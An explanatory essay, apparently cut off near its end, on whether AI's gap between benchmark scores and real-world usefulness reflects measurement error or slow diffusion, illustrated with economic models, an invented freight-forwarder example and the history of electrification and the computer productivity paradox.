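# Whether overstated benchmarks and slow adoption can be separated as explanations of AI's usefulness gap

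## The gap between test scores and useful work, and its two explanations

The usefulness gap is the difference between the practical value an AI system's benchmark scores suggest and the value it delivers in real work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, and developers and outside testers publish the share of tasks each new model gets right. Scores have risen fast for years, while most people's working day has changed much less. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Patel said one would expect models this clever to have had a larger effect on the economy. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, agreed and called the mismatch one of the most confusing things about current models.

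One explanation for the gap is that test scores overstate what AI systems can reliably do. Another is that the abilities are real, but people and organisations are slow to use them. Both could be partly true, in which case it is not obvious that we can determine how much of the gap each accounts for.

The strongest models of late 2026, among them Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, build software and do mathematical research. The evaluation group METR rated models by the length of the tasks they could finish, but that measure has saturated, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that even the older GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on about 70% of a set of specialised tasks from 44 occupations. Yet only 25.0% of US business establishments use AI, according to Census Bureau survey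 figures reported in December in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In August, 16% of US employees used AI daily in their jobs and 53% used it at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's running poll, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In McKinsey's global survey of companies, *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive, but the share who reported that it had contributed to operating profit was practically the same as a year earlier.

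### Two explanations, each of which could be false

Measurement error is the amount by which a benchmark score overstates how well a system does the real work that people take the score to represent. Most benchmarks, as Epoch AI points out, consist of narrow tasks (fix this bug, solve this problem, write this report), whereas real jobs are messier. Training may be another source of error, as Sutskever suggested in the interview. Companies now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts practice tasks and is rewarded for good attempts. He thinks the people who choose these tasks unintentionally take inspiration from the benchmarks because they want good scores on release day. He compared the result to a student who wins programming contests after 10,000 hours of practice but would not be expected to have a better career than a gifted friend who practised for 100.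 He presented this as conjecture, based partly on what he had heard about other companies.

Diffusion lag is the delay between a system being able to do useful work and people and organisations using it for that work. OpenAI has been the clearest advocate of this explanation. Its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the phrase "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. According to Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, attributed the shortfall to employees giving the models tasks that are too small, such as a web search, or far too big.

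OpenAI also reports that, among customers on the same paid ChatGPT plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much of the model's reasoning effort as the median user, and the average OpenAI employee uses fifteen times as much. Of the people who use its business product in a given month, 19% have never tried data analysis and 14% have never used a reasoning model. These figures show that many people leave features unused. They are weaker evidence that the features would have helped, since reasoning effort is a quantity of computation and people with harder problems will naturally use more of it. OpenAI concedes that the proxy is imperfect. To show that the unused ability is real, the company cites a benchmark, which is the kind of evidence that someone who attributes the gap to measurement error distrusts.

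The two explanations predict different results for a user who wants the system to work, has the money and permission to use it, and has prepared properly for it. If measurement error explains the gap, the system will do this user's real task noticeably worse than its score implied. If diffusion lag explains it, the system will perform as well as its score implied, and the gap exists only because such users are rare. Each explanation can therefore be tested, and both could be wrong. The scores might be accurate and the users diligent, yet the value could still be small because the tasks the systems do well account for little of the work's cost.

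Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, is close to being this user. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real work from Epoch, her own organisation. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the group's own index of benchmark results. Epoch's staff are hard to call reluctant or ill-informed, so the result is evidence for measurement error. But the evidence is weaker than it first seems, because a score is overstated only if it implied work of an employee's standard, and a model that falls short of that standard may still save a colleague hours.

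### The terms, in one dental surgery

Suppose a receptionist at a dental surgery spends much of each morning handling emails from patients who want to move an appointment. A model picks a correct new slot 95% of the time on a benchmark of such emails, each with a tidy calendar attached. This score is evidence of the model's *capability*, meaning what it can do at least under favourable conditions.

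The surgery's own emails are less tidy. A mother wants both children seen together, someone writes "same time as usual", and the calendar shows the hygienist as free on Thursdays, though everyone in the building knows she isn't. *True reliability* is how often the system does the real task correctly under working conditions, including repeated and odd cases. If it is 80 in 100, the 15-point gap between it and the test score is measurement error.

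Now the receptionist writes down the rules that were only in her head, and a colleague corrects the calendar. The surgery pays for a *scaffold*, software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions so that it can act as an agent. Here, the scaffold lets the model open the calendar and move the booking itself. The receptionist learns which emails to handle herself. All of this is *complementary investment*, which is whatever users add to make a technology useful, such as training, software, data, checks and reorganised work. With it, the surgery gets 97 emails in 100 right using the same model. The 97 is the *effective capability*, what a model achieves together with complementary investment.

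*Adoption* is the decision to use the system at all. *Diffusion* is its spread, from the rebooking emails to the reminders and the billing, and from this surgery to others. People often confuse the two, which makes the statistics less useful. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, separates them by measuring whether a firm uses AI, in which of its functions, and for which of its workers' tasks. Around the turn of the year, 18% of US firms used AI in some business function, but those firms employed 32% of the workforce covered. AI use can be widespread but very light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms were using AI, while the executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week.

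Adoption figures, like benchmark scores, depend on how they are measured. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms said yes. It then changed the wording to "any of its business functions". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the Bureau's data that the share was around 30% by February. Some of the increase reflects growth in use and some reflects the new wording, so the two series are not comparable.

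### What "the AI can do"

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "what the AI can do", which may mean the bare model or the model with a good scaffold and a practised user. Two people can agree about every email on the day the surgery got 80 right and still explain the shortfall differently. Someone who has the bare model in mind will say that the AI did worse than its score, which is measurement error. Someone who has the well-equipped model in mind will say that the AI can get 97 right, as the surgery later found, and that the surgery was slow, which is diffusion lag.

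The public statements shift between these meanings, though the three here could all be describing the same customer. OpenAI measures its overhang by comparing typical users with heavy ones, so its phrase "what AI tools can do" means something close to what they do for practised users. Sutskever was talking about the model itself when he described asking one to fix a bug, only for it to introduce a second bug and then bring back the first when he complained. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in a passage that Willison (2026) reposted, interpreted OpenAI's talk of a gap as a way to avoid admitting that its product does not clearly fit a market.

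Benchmark scores don't settle which meaning is right, because a score seldom measures the bare model alone. Whoever runs the test writes the instructions and, for agents, supplies the tools. The thought experiment has the same problem, because its result depends on how prepared the "prepared" user is. If preparation can include a clerk who checks and corrects every email, almost any model will pass, and diffusion lag becomes the explanation by definition. The thought experiment can separate the two explanations only if the amount of preparation is fixed beforehand, at a level the score could reasonably be taken to assume.

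### Three senses of "separable"

Two explanations are separable *in meaning* if each can be defined without the other, as overstated benchmarks and slow adoption easily can. A doctor's surgery might own an excellent system that nobody uses, or it might make heavy use of one that gets bookings wrong. Once the parties say which "AI" they mean, the remaining dispute is about cause and estimation.

They are separable *in cause* if one can change without changing the other. Sometimes that happens: a regulator who permits AI in a trade where it was forbidden changes how many people use it and leaves the model as it was. But the economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a reason to expect the two to move together. His illustration is a bridge. The pylons are tasks that the AI has mastered, and the planks between them sag more the longer the span. Half the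 spans are 2 metres long and half are 8, so an engineer who averages over spans reports 5 metres. A walker spends only a fifth of the crossing on the short spans and four fifths on the long ones, which makes the average she experiences

$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ metres.}$$

If she tolerates at most 6 and can't see where the pylons are, she is right to stay off a bridge that is safe by the engineer's figure. In the adoption statistics she is one more person who has not taken up the technology, and the reason is reliability. If the number of pylons doubles and nothing else changes, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, her average falls to 3.4, and she crosses.

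The full model has the same structure. Mastered tasks lie scattered at random along a line with density $\lambda$, so the average gap between neighbours is $1/\lambda$. A task that comes up at random is more likely to land in a long gap than a short one, and the gap it lands in has average length $2/\lambda$. In Gans's set-up the expected squared error is a sixth of that length, so someone who cannot tell good regions from bad should use the system only if

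$$q \ge \frac{1}{3\lambda},$$

where $q$ is the error that the user can bear before doing without the system becomes the better choice. A better model raises $\lambda$. Cheaper checking, which is a complementary investment, raises $q$. Either one can tip the same user into adopting, and it makes little sense to ask which side of the inequality did it. There is another route as well. A walker who learns to see the pylons can cross the short spans and leave the long ones alone, so practice gets value out of a bridge that was too dangerous to use blind.

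This result is theoretical. It assumes that tasks vary along one dimension, its numbers are not based on data, and the size of the effect depends on the benchmark weighting short and long gaps equally. A later version, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), states more generally that a system does worse in deployment than on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation uses most are the ones the system handles worst. A benchmark's measurement error therefore differs from one organisation to the next, and the score will understate the system's performance at an organisation whose daily work happens to fall where the system is strong.

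The remaining sense is separability *in estimation*, or whether data can show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. Adoption figures help less with this than they appear to, because a firm that tried AI and found it too unreliable answers "no" to the Census Bureau, as does a firm that never tried it. Gallup finds that employees in AI-adopting organisations who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely to use it a few times a week or more. This could reflect diffusion lag, with managers as the bottleneck, but managers probably also support AI most readily in teams where it works. Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over three years. The tools may have done too little, or an hour and a half of use a week may be too little to have a detectable effect.

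The gap is also hard to measure because a benchmark score is a percentage of tasks, while usefulness is measured in hours or money. The gap has no size until someone decides what a score of 95 should have been worth in those units. Even then, a better model and a better-prepared user may together produce a gain that neither would have produced alone. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, and anyone dividing the gap between the two explanations has to decide where to count it. Estimating even the rest requires cases where either the model or its users stayed the same while the other changed.

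## A constructed example: one firm deciding whether to delegate a task

Suppose a freight forwarder, which arranges transport for other companies' goods, is deciding whether to let an AI agent prepare its customs declarations. The numbers here are invented. Each declaration takes 20 steps, such as reading the invoice, finding the tariff code and converting the weights, and a mistake in any step makes the declaration wrong. If the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it gets a whole declaration right with probability $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. At 99.5% per step, the probability is $0.995^{20}$, or about 90%.

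A correct declaration saves £100 of a clerk's time. A wrong one costs £200, because the goods wait at the port while someone sorts it out. If $p$ is the probability of success, the expected gain per declaration is

$$100p - 200(1-p) = 300p - 200.$$

That comes to 28 pence if the agent is 98% reliable per step and about £71 if it is 99.5% reliable. Because 28 pence wouldn't cover the software licence, the firm is right to refuse the first agent and adopt the second.

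More generally, if success is worth $B$ and failure costs $L$, delegation pays when

$$p \ge \frac{L}{B+L}.$$

The forwarder needs a success rate of two thirds, while a firm that loses £900 from each failure needs 90%. The required rate can also fall without any change to the model. If a clerk checks each declaration and catches the bad ones early enough that a failure costs only £50, the forwarder needs a success rate of only one third. The agent that was barely worth having now earns about £50 per declaration, minus the cost of the clerk's time.

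Both published figures, 98% for steps and 67% for declarations, could be accurate. The measurement error arises when someone reads 98% as the share of declarations the agent will get right. The independence assumption also matters, because 98% accuracy per step will produce more than 67% correct declarations if the same awkward consignments cause mistakes at several steps, or if the agent corrects its own mistakes.

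Economists call this kind of production an O-ring process, after a 1993 model by Michael Kremer. In such a process, making some steps more reliable raises the value of the others, as the economist David Autor points out in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022). For the forwarder, improving one step from 98% to 99.5% is worth about £3.07 per declaration when the other 19 steps are at 98%, and about £4.09 when they are at 99.5%.

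### Many firms and two ways to draw an S-curve

Now suppose there are many firms, and the success rates they require are spread evenly from 60% to 100%. An agent that succeeds 67% of the time is good enough for about 17% of them, and one that succeeds 90% of the time is good enough for about 76%. If each firm adopts the agent on the day it becomes worthwhile, adoption more than quadruples without any firm having been slow. Surveys suggest that real firms do hold agents back because they are not reliable enough.

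The example is a threshold model of diffusion, which economists often call a probit model. Geroski (2000), in *Models of technology diffusion*, surveyed the literature and found that the most common account was a different one, the epidemic model. There, the speed of adoption depends on how fast people learn that a technology exists, what it does and how to use it. In the simplest version, they learn from those who already have it. If $x$ is the share of firms that have adopted and $\beta$ measures how readily the news passes between them, then

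$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \beta x(1-x).$$

Adoption starts slowly because there are few users to learn from and ends slowly because few firms are left to tell, which produces an S-curve. The threshold model also produces one. In its textbook form, most firms' requirements cluster around the middle of the range, so steady improvement satisfies a few firms, then many, then the last few. In the example, the requirements are evenly spread, and the curve gets its shape from how reliability improves. No firm adopts while the success rate is below 60%, and close to 100%, each halving of the error rate adds fewer adopters than the one before.

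The table shows both models over five years. In the threshold model, the agent's error rate per step starts at 4% and halves every year. In the epidemic model, the agent is nearly perfect throughout, 5% of firms have it at the start, and $\beta$ is 1.38 a year.

| Year | Adoption in the threshold model | Adoption in the epidemic model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 54% | 45% |
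| 3 | 76% | 77% |
| 4 | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 94% | 98% |

It would be hard to tell the two columns apart in a survey with the usual sampling error and changes of wording. With a different spread of requirements they would match exactly, because the threshold model can reproduce any rising curve if the thresholds can be chosen freely. Yet diffusion lag explains all of the epidemic column and none of the threshold column. *Models of Technology Diffusion* describes other processes that produce the same shape, including herd behaviour once one variant of a technology gains a lead.

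Better evidence would be a sudden jump in reliability at a time when firms' contacts and information stayed the same. Adoption would jump too under the threshold model, but not under the pure epidemic model. It would also help to know which firms adopt first, since the threshold model predicts firms that lose little when the agent fails and the epidemic model predicts firms with well-informed neighbours. Even then the models can be hard to tell apart, because the news that passes between firms may be about reliability. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, an experiment with 577 people, Anthis, Cha and colleagues found that seeing more errors made people use the AI less. Someone who has watched an agent fail may well tell others.

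### Dividing a gap of 90

For the single forwarder, we measure usefulness as the value it gets from AI in a year. Benchmark scores led it to expect £100,000, but it gets £10,000. Suppose the firm knew how much it would get if the agent were as reliable as the scores implied, if the firm reorganised its work around the agent, or if both happened. These numbers are invented and do not follow from the 20-step calculation.

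| | Work as it is | Work reorganised |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability as it is | 10 | 25 |
| Reliability fixed | 30 | 100 |

If reliability improves before the firm reorganises, that adds 20 points and reorganising then adds 70. If the firm reorganises first, that adds 15 points and better reliability then adds 75. Reliability therefore explains either 20 or 75 of the 90 missing points, depending on the order. Someone who blames the benchmarks can truthfully claim 75 points and someone who blames slow firms can truthfully claim 70, but these add up to 145, more than the whole gap. Better reliability alone adds 20 points and reorganising alone adds 15. The other 55 are the interaction, which appears only when both changes have happened.

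The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. Fixing reliability alone multiplies usefulness by 3, and reorganising alone multiplies it by 2.5. If the effects simply multiplied, the two together would bring the firm from 10 to 75. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the increase would then divide cleanly, with 55% due to reliability and 45% to reorganisation in either order. In pounds, the very same case would still contain an interaction of 30. With the numbers in the table, the two together reach 100, which is a third more than 75, and the logarithm of the tenfold increase splits as

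$$\ln 10 = \ln 3 + \ln 2.5 + \ln \tfrac{4}{3}, \qquad 2.303 = 1.099 + 0.916 + 0.288.$$

The interaction is now an eighth of the total, compared with 61% in pounds, although nothing about the firm has changed. Pounds are the natural unit for deciding what to spend, and logarithms suit comparisons of growth rates, but the question "how much of the gap is due to reliability?" doesn't specify which to use.

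If better reliability and reorganised work are each useless without the other, no choice of scale can separate their contributions. The values in the table are then 10, 10, 10 and 100. Each change alone adds zero in pounds, logarithms or any other unit, so the whole gap is interaction.

Logarithms also fail to separate the causes when one of them brings about the other. Let usefulness be $V = R \times W$, where $R$ is the contribution of reliability and $W$ that of the way the work is organised. If firms reorganise because the agent has become reliable, $W$ depends on $R$, and

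$$\ln V = \ln R + \ln W(R).$$

The two terms still add up to the total, but the second would have been smaller without the better model. An accountant would credit the second term to reorganisation, though a historian might credit all of it to reliability.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this kind of dependence. It models a job as a sequence of steps, in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a "chain" and a person checks only the output of the last. In one example, a data scientist has the AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and then reads the report. The check takes the same amount of work however many steps come before it, so a longer chain saves human work but is less likely to succeed as a whole.

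The forwarder can do the same calculation. Suppose it requires each stretch of work between checks to be correct at least 90% of the time. If the agent gets each step right 98% of the time, it can do five steps before someone has to check, so a 20-step declaration needs four checks. At 99.5%, it can do all 20 steps with one check at the end. If a check costs £25, four checks use up the £100 that a correct declaration saves. Improving from 98% to 98.5% would still leave the firm with four checks and almost no benefit. Demirer and colleagues derive the general pattern, in which better AI may bring little benefit until it crosses a threshold, and then the best way of organising the work changes abruptly.

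They also looked for chains in data on which occupational tasks people do with AI. Tasks done with AI came in consecutive blocks more often than by chance, and a given kind of step was more likely to be done with AI where its neighbours were too. A language model had supplied the task order for one of the two datasets, but the blocks also appeared in business processes that practitioners had ordered themselves. This supports the idea that neighbouring steps affect each other, though it doesn't show that a rise in reliability caused any particular firm to reorganise.

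*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) reaches a similar result by modeling how workers allocate their time. When a firm automates one task, the worker can concentrate on the rest. That changes the return to automating the next task, so firms may have to automate several together or none, even if the AI improves smoothly. In the forwarder's table, this would make the step from 30 to 100 much larger than the step from 10 to 25.

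The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each cause's contribution over the possible orders. Reliability gets the average of 20 and 75, which is 47.5, and reorganisation gets the average of 15 and 70, which is 42.5. These shares add up to 90, but no forwarder could observe a gain of 47.5 from improving reliability. It would gain 20 if it improved reliability today, or 75 if it had already reorganised. The rule splits the 55 points of interaction equally because it treats the two causes symmetrically, and no experiment could show that a different split was wrong.

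The result also depends on how finely one divides the causes. If the gap closes only when everything is in place, and the two causes are reliability and reorganisation, reliability gets half. If someone splits reorganisation into training and software, reliability gets a third, though the agent hasn't changed. An averaging rule is useful when people have to agree on a number, as partners do when they share a profit, but it can't show how much of the gap each cause was responsible for.

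### Gans's model of uneven performance

So far the agent has had one success rate for every declaration. Joshua Gans's model, with its bridge of pylons and sagging planks, drops that simplification. In Gans's set-up, the right answer varies from task to task along a randomly wandering line. The AI knows the answer at scattered points and fills in between the nearest two. At distance $d$ from one end of a gap of length $X$, its expected squared error is

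$$\sigma^2 = \frac{d(X-d)}{X},$$

which is zero at either end, $X/4$ in the middle and $X/6$ on average. Using the AI on a task is worth $1-\sigma^2/q$ to the user, where $q$ is again the error she can bear, so a perfect answer is worth 1.

As on the bridge, the user spends more time in the long gaps. How much this matters depends on the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average, $1/\lambda$. A benchmark that tests each gap equally reports an average error of $1/(6\lambda)$, whereas the user experiences

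$$\frac{1+\mathrm{CV}^2}{6\lambda}.$$

On the bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres, the CV is 0.6, so the walker's 6.8 metres is 1.36 times the engineer's 5. When the known points are scattered at random, the CV is 1 and the error measured on the benchmark is half the error that users meet.

Gans's later version drops the geometry and compares the organisation's mix of tasks with the benchmark's. For tasks that fall into categories, with loss $\ell_k$ in category $k$, the deployment loss exceeds the benchmark loss by

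$$\sum_k (w_k - b_k)\,\ell_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the category's share of the firm's work and $b_k$ its share of the benchmark. Suppose the agent fails on 10% of routine consignments, 20% of mixed ones and 60% of returned goods, and a benchmark weights the three equally. Its success rate is 70%, just above the two thirds that the forwarder needs. A firm that mostly handles returns, with shares of 20, 20 and 60%, will see a success rate of 58% and lose £26 on each declaration. A firm with shares of 80, 10 and 10% will see 84% and gain £52. The agent is the same in both firms, and so is its published score.

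A manager who rolls out AI because of its average score will sometimes do so too early. In Gans's model this happens whenever the benchmark error is below $q$ but the experienced error is above it. The walker who tolerates 6 metres and believes the engineer's figure of 5 starts across the bridge and regrets it. Employees may make the problem worse, because delegating saves them effort even on tasks where the firm loses by it. An overstated benchmark can therefore raise adoption for a while, so wide use does not prove that the scores were right.

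An audit of the firm's own work can prevent this. If the forwarder thinks its work is equally likely to resemble the returns firm's or the routine firm's, adopting without an audit brings an average of £13 a declaration. Auditing first and adopting only if the mix is favourable brings an average of £26, so the audit is worth £13 a declaration, minus its cost. If both mixes were profitable, the audit would be worth nothing, because the firm would adopt either way. Gans asks developers to publish results by category so that each organisation can apply its own weights. The firm would then not need to test the system itself, but it would still need to know its own mix.

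After adoption, the firm can have workers check whether the system is reliable on the task in front of them and do the task by hand if it isn't. Checking is worthwhile if it costs less than the bad delegations it prevents. Gans concludes that checking is most valuable when a system is almost good enough, which is right if the firm is free to refuse the system. His formula compares checking with delegating everything, so it gives the largest benefit when the system is terrible. But a firm can decline to use a terrible system, so the benefit of checking peaks at the adoption threshold, where delegating everything without checking gains nothing. Gans's formulas imply that a user who could see how reliable the system was on each task would delegate about 62% of tasks and get about a third of the gain from perfect answers on all of them, before subtracting the cost of checking.

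Investment in reliability can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a bridge has a 2-metre span and an 8-metre span, and there is one pylon to add. The walker's average, which weights each span by its length, starts at 6.8 metres. A pylon in the middle of the long span lowers it to 3.6, but one in the middle of the short span lowers it only to 6.6, which is still more than she will tolerate. The engineer, who averages over spans, reports 3.3 metres in both cases. A developer working to improve the score therefore has no reason to choose the long span, even though the walker will cross only if the pylon is there.

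### Which assumptions matter

The factor of two comes from scattering the known points randomly, but users experience a larger error than the benchmark's with any uneven spacing. The two errors are equal only if the spacing is perfectly regular. Using a single dimension also matters little, because with more dimensions users still meet large empty regions disproportionately often, although the exact factor may differ.

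The assumption about where tasks fall matters far more. In the geometric version, tasks arrive evenly, so the large gaps receive the most work. But a developer who trains on common work might well place the known points where the tasks are, and the benchmark could then understate what most users get. The later version allows for this, but it no longer implies that scores generally overstate usefulness.

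The baseline model also treats the loss from an error as proportional to its size. Gans considers what happens if large errors cause disproportionately large losses. A firm with much at stake may then rightly prefer a system with worse average performance but fewer large errors. Its refusal to buy the top-ranked model would look like slow adoption to anyone judging by the ranking.

The gain from a better model also depends on what users know. A user who can tell which tasks the model does well gains from every improvement on the tasks she delegates, while one who can't gains nothing from improvements that leave the model below the adoption threshold. In practice people learn by trying, and Gans shows that they can miss improvements as a result, because they get feedback only on the tasks they delegate and carry their old caution over to each new version. If people can't learn about a task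 from experience with very different ones, an improvement on the tasks they avoid has no effect until somebody tries one. The resulting delay is diffusion lag by any definition, and an earlier model's unreliability caused it. The argument assumes that a new version is never worse at anything. If updates sometimes break what used to work, some of the caution is justified.

Gans divides the gain from a new version into the improvement on tasks that users already delegated and the value of the tasks they newly delegate. With $V_0$ and $V_1$ for the error on a task before and after the update, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ equal to 1 if the user delegates it and 0 if not, the gain is the average over tasks of

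$$\frac{V_0-V_1}{q}\,\pi_0 + \left(1-\frac{V_1}{q}\right)(\pi_1-\pi_0).$$

Gans's formula divides the gain between better models and wider use, which the two-by-two table failed to do, but only by counting the better model first, so that newly delegated tasks are valued at the new model's reliability. Suppose the old agent would have lost the forwarder £20 on each declaration for returned goods, so the forwarder kept those for its clerks, and the new agent gains £30 on each. The formula credits the whole £30 to wider use. If wider use is instead valued at the old reliability, it gets minus £20 and the better model gets £50.

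## Computers and the productivity statistics: an earlier dispute over mismeasurement and delay

Economists had a similar argument about computers. In a 1987 book review in the New York Times, the growth economist Robert Solow remarked that signs of the computer age were visible everywhere except in the figures for productivity. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, quote his complaint that productivity growth had slowed during what everyone felt to be a technological revolution. US output per hour grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

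Brynjolfsson (1993), in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, listed four possible explanations. The statistics might mismeasure what firms produced and used. The benefits might lag while people learned and adjusted. Computers might help one firm take profits from another without adding to the total. Or managers might be using computers badly. Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed a simpler possibility, that computers weren't everywhere in an economic sense because they made up a small share of the capital stock.

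### Factories and the electric motor

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David offered factory electrification as a precedent for the lag. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson summarise his account in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019). At least half of US factories had no electricity until 1919, about thirty years after industry began moving to the type of alternating current that suits large motors. Early adopters mostly wanted cheaper power. A steam-powered factory had one engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Replacing the engine with an electric motor saved some money but left the building unchanged.

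The larger gain came when managers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which made assembly lines practical. This layout took up to thirty years to spread. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that productivity grew by less than 1.5% a year in the first 25 years of the electric motor and the combustion engine, then sped up for a decade from 1915. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the acceleration in manufacturing after the First World War to the new kind of factory.

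Computers followed a similar course. US labour productivity growth rose to 2.8% a year between 1995 and 2004, then fell back to 1.3%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider the rise at least a partial resolution of Solow's paradox.

Electrification is not a pure case of delay, though writers on AI often cite it as a precedent, as the essay *AI as Normal Technology* does. Electric power was at first only slightly better than what it replaced, according to research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, and manufacturers knew a great deal about running the old kind of factory. An owner who kept his steam engine in 1895 may have correctly calculated that switching was not worthwhile. People also choose electricity as a precedent because they know it succeeded. Someone who expected in 1960 that nuclear power would become too cheap to meter after a lag would have been wrong.

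### Four explanations for AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave a new list of four explanations for why progress in AI had not raised productivity growth: false hopes, mismeasurement, gains that went to a few firms or that rivals wasted fighting over them, and lags in implementation.

"Mismeasurement" on both lists means that output statistics miss benefits people already enjoy, such as free online services that take up hours of their day and barely count towards GDP. Such errors would hide some of the good AI is already doing, whereas the suspected error in benchmark scores would make AI look more capable than it is. Overstated benchmarks therefore correspond to the first item on the new list, false hopes.

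Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought it too early to dismiss the optimists. Their evidence included a benchmark, the error rate in labelling photographs from the ImageNet collection, which had fallen from over 30% in 2010 to under 5% in 2016, about the human level. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) opens with a reason to be wary of such evidence, in a quotation from Alexander Kleiner, a roboticist who left academia to work at iRobot. He found that the company's robots had to cope with millions of homes, while published results, including his own, mostly came from a handful of environments.

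They also rejected mismeasurement as the main explanation, partly because GDP had missed many benefits of earlier technologies too, and favored delay instead. Earlier research had found that the productivity gains associated with firms' spending on information technology were small after one year and peaked after about seven. Firms installing large business-planning systems almost always spent several times as much on training and process redesign as on the hardware and software.

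### How delay produced mismeasurement

That spending on training and redesign can make measured productivity look lower than it is. Suppose the freight forwarder has 100 staff, who produce £10m of services a year. For one year, ten of them stop serving customers to write down procedures, retrain colleagues and reorganise the office around an AI agent. Recorded output falls to £9m with the same 100 staff, so productivity appears to drop by 10%. But the ten have produced a better-organised firm. If the reorganisation is worth the £1m it cost, true output is still £10m. The accounts leave out that £1m because accountants rarely record reorganisation as an asset.

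The next year all 100 go back to serving customers, and the new organisation adds £200,000 to their output. Recorded output is £10.2m, and productivity appears to jump by 13%. This time the statistics overstate the improvement because they leave out an input. The extra £200,000 is a return on the £1m invested the year before. A full account would show that the firm turns inputs into output exactly as efficiently as it did at the start.

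Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the dip and later rise in measured productivity. The measure they have in mind is total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs, including capital. For a single type of capital, their formula for the error in its growth rate is

$$g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{measured}} = \left(\frac{\lambda}{z}-1\right)\frac{zI}{Y}\,(g_I - g_K).$$

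Here $zI/Y$ is recorded investment as a share of output, and $\lambda/z$ is the full value of an investment, including the hidden part, per pound recorded. Investment grows at the rate $g_I$ and the capital stock at $g_K$. Suppose each recorded pound comes with two hidden pounds, recorded investment is 2% of output, and investment grows by 30% a year while the stock grows by 10%. Measured productivity growth is then too low by $2 \times 0.02 \times 0.2$, or 0.8 percentage points. Once investment grows more slowly than the stock, measured productivity growth is too high. The error is zero when the two grow at the same rate, even if firms are still making hidden investments.

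Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used the stock market to estimate the hidden investment. If investors value a company at several dollars more for each extra dollar of software it owns, the excess may reflect the training and reorganisation that came with the software. In the published version of their paper (2021), they estimate that counting the hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software raises the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure. Software accounts for most of this. In slides on the same work, Syverson (2022) put software's contribution at 12.4% and hardware's at 3.7% for 2016.

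In the 2018 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked whether hidden investment in AI could explain the slowdown in US growth. To do so, it would have had to reach about $107 billion in 2017, or 2.7 to 4.1 times recorded corporate investment in AI. They considered this ratio plausible, since the market had valued computers at even higher multiples, but thought AI investment before 2017 was too small to explain much of the slowdown.

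These estimates depend on investors valuing companies correctly. If investors overvalue companies that buy a fashionable technology, the method counts the excess value as a hidden asset, and therefore as mismeasurement. The multiplier $\lambda/z$ also combines the value of assets that the accounts leave out with the cost of adjusting quickly, such as output lost while new equipment is being installed. The correction for mismeasurement therefore includes part of the cost of delay.

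Mismeasurement and lags were separate items on the 1993 list, but in the J-curve the lag causes the mismeasurement. The forwarder's year of reorganising both delays the benefit and lowers recorded output, so it would make no sense to divide the 10% drop between lag and mismeasurement.

This mechanism affects one side of the usefulness gap, the value that AI appears to deliver. It cannot make a benchmark score wrong, because the score doesn't depend on how a customer's staff spend their time. When companies tell McKinsey that AI has not added to their operating profit, some of them may be paying for reorganisation that will bring profits later. The gap would then look larger than it is, even if the scores were accurate and the companies had started promptly.

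### Evidence from factories

The J-curve began as an account of national statistics. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for it inside firms, using Census Bureau surveys of US manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. They studied predictive AI that came before today's language models, such as machine vision for quality control. A plant one standard deviation higher on the study's index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after adjusting for many other differences. A second method, intended to isolate cause and effect, gave a loss of about 44%, but only for plants whose decision to adopt depended on whether they had the expertise. McElheran and colleagues don't regard that figure as typical.

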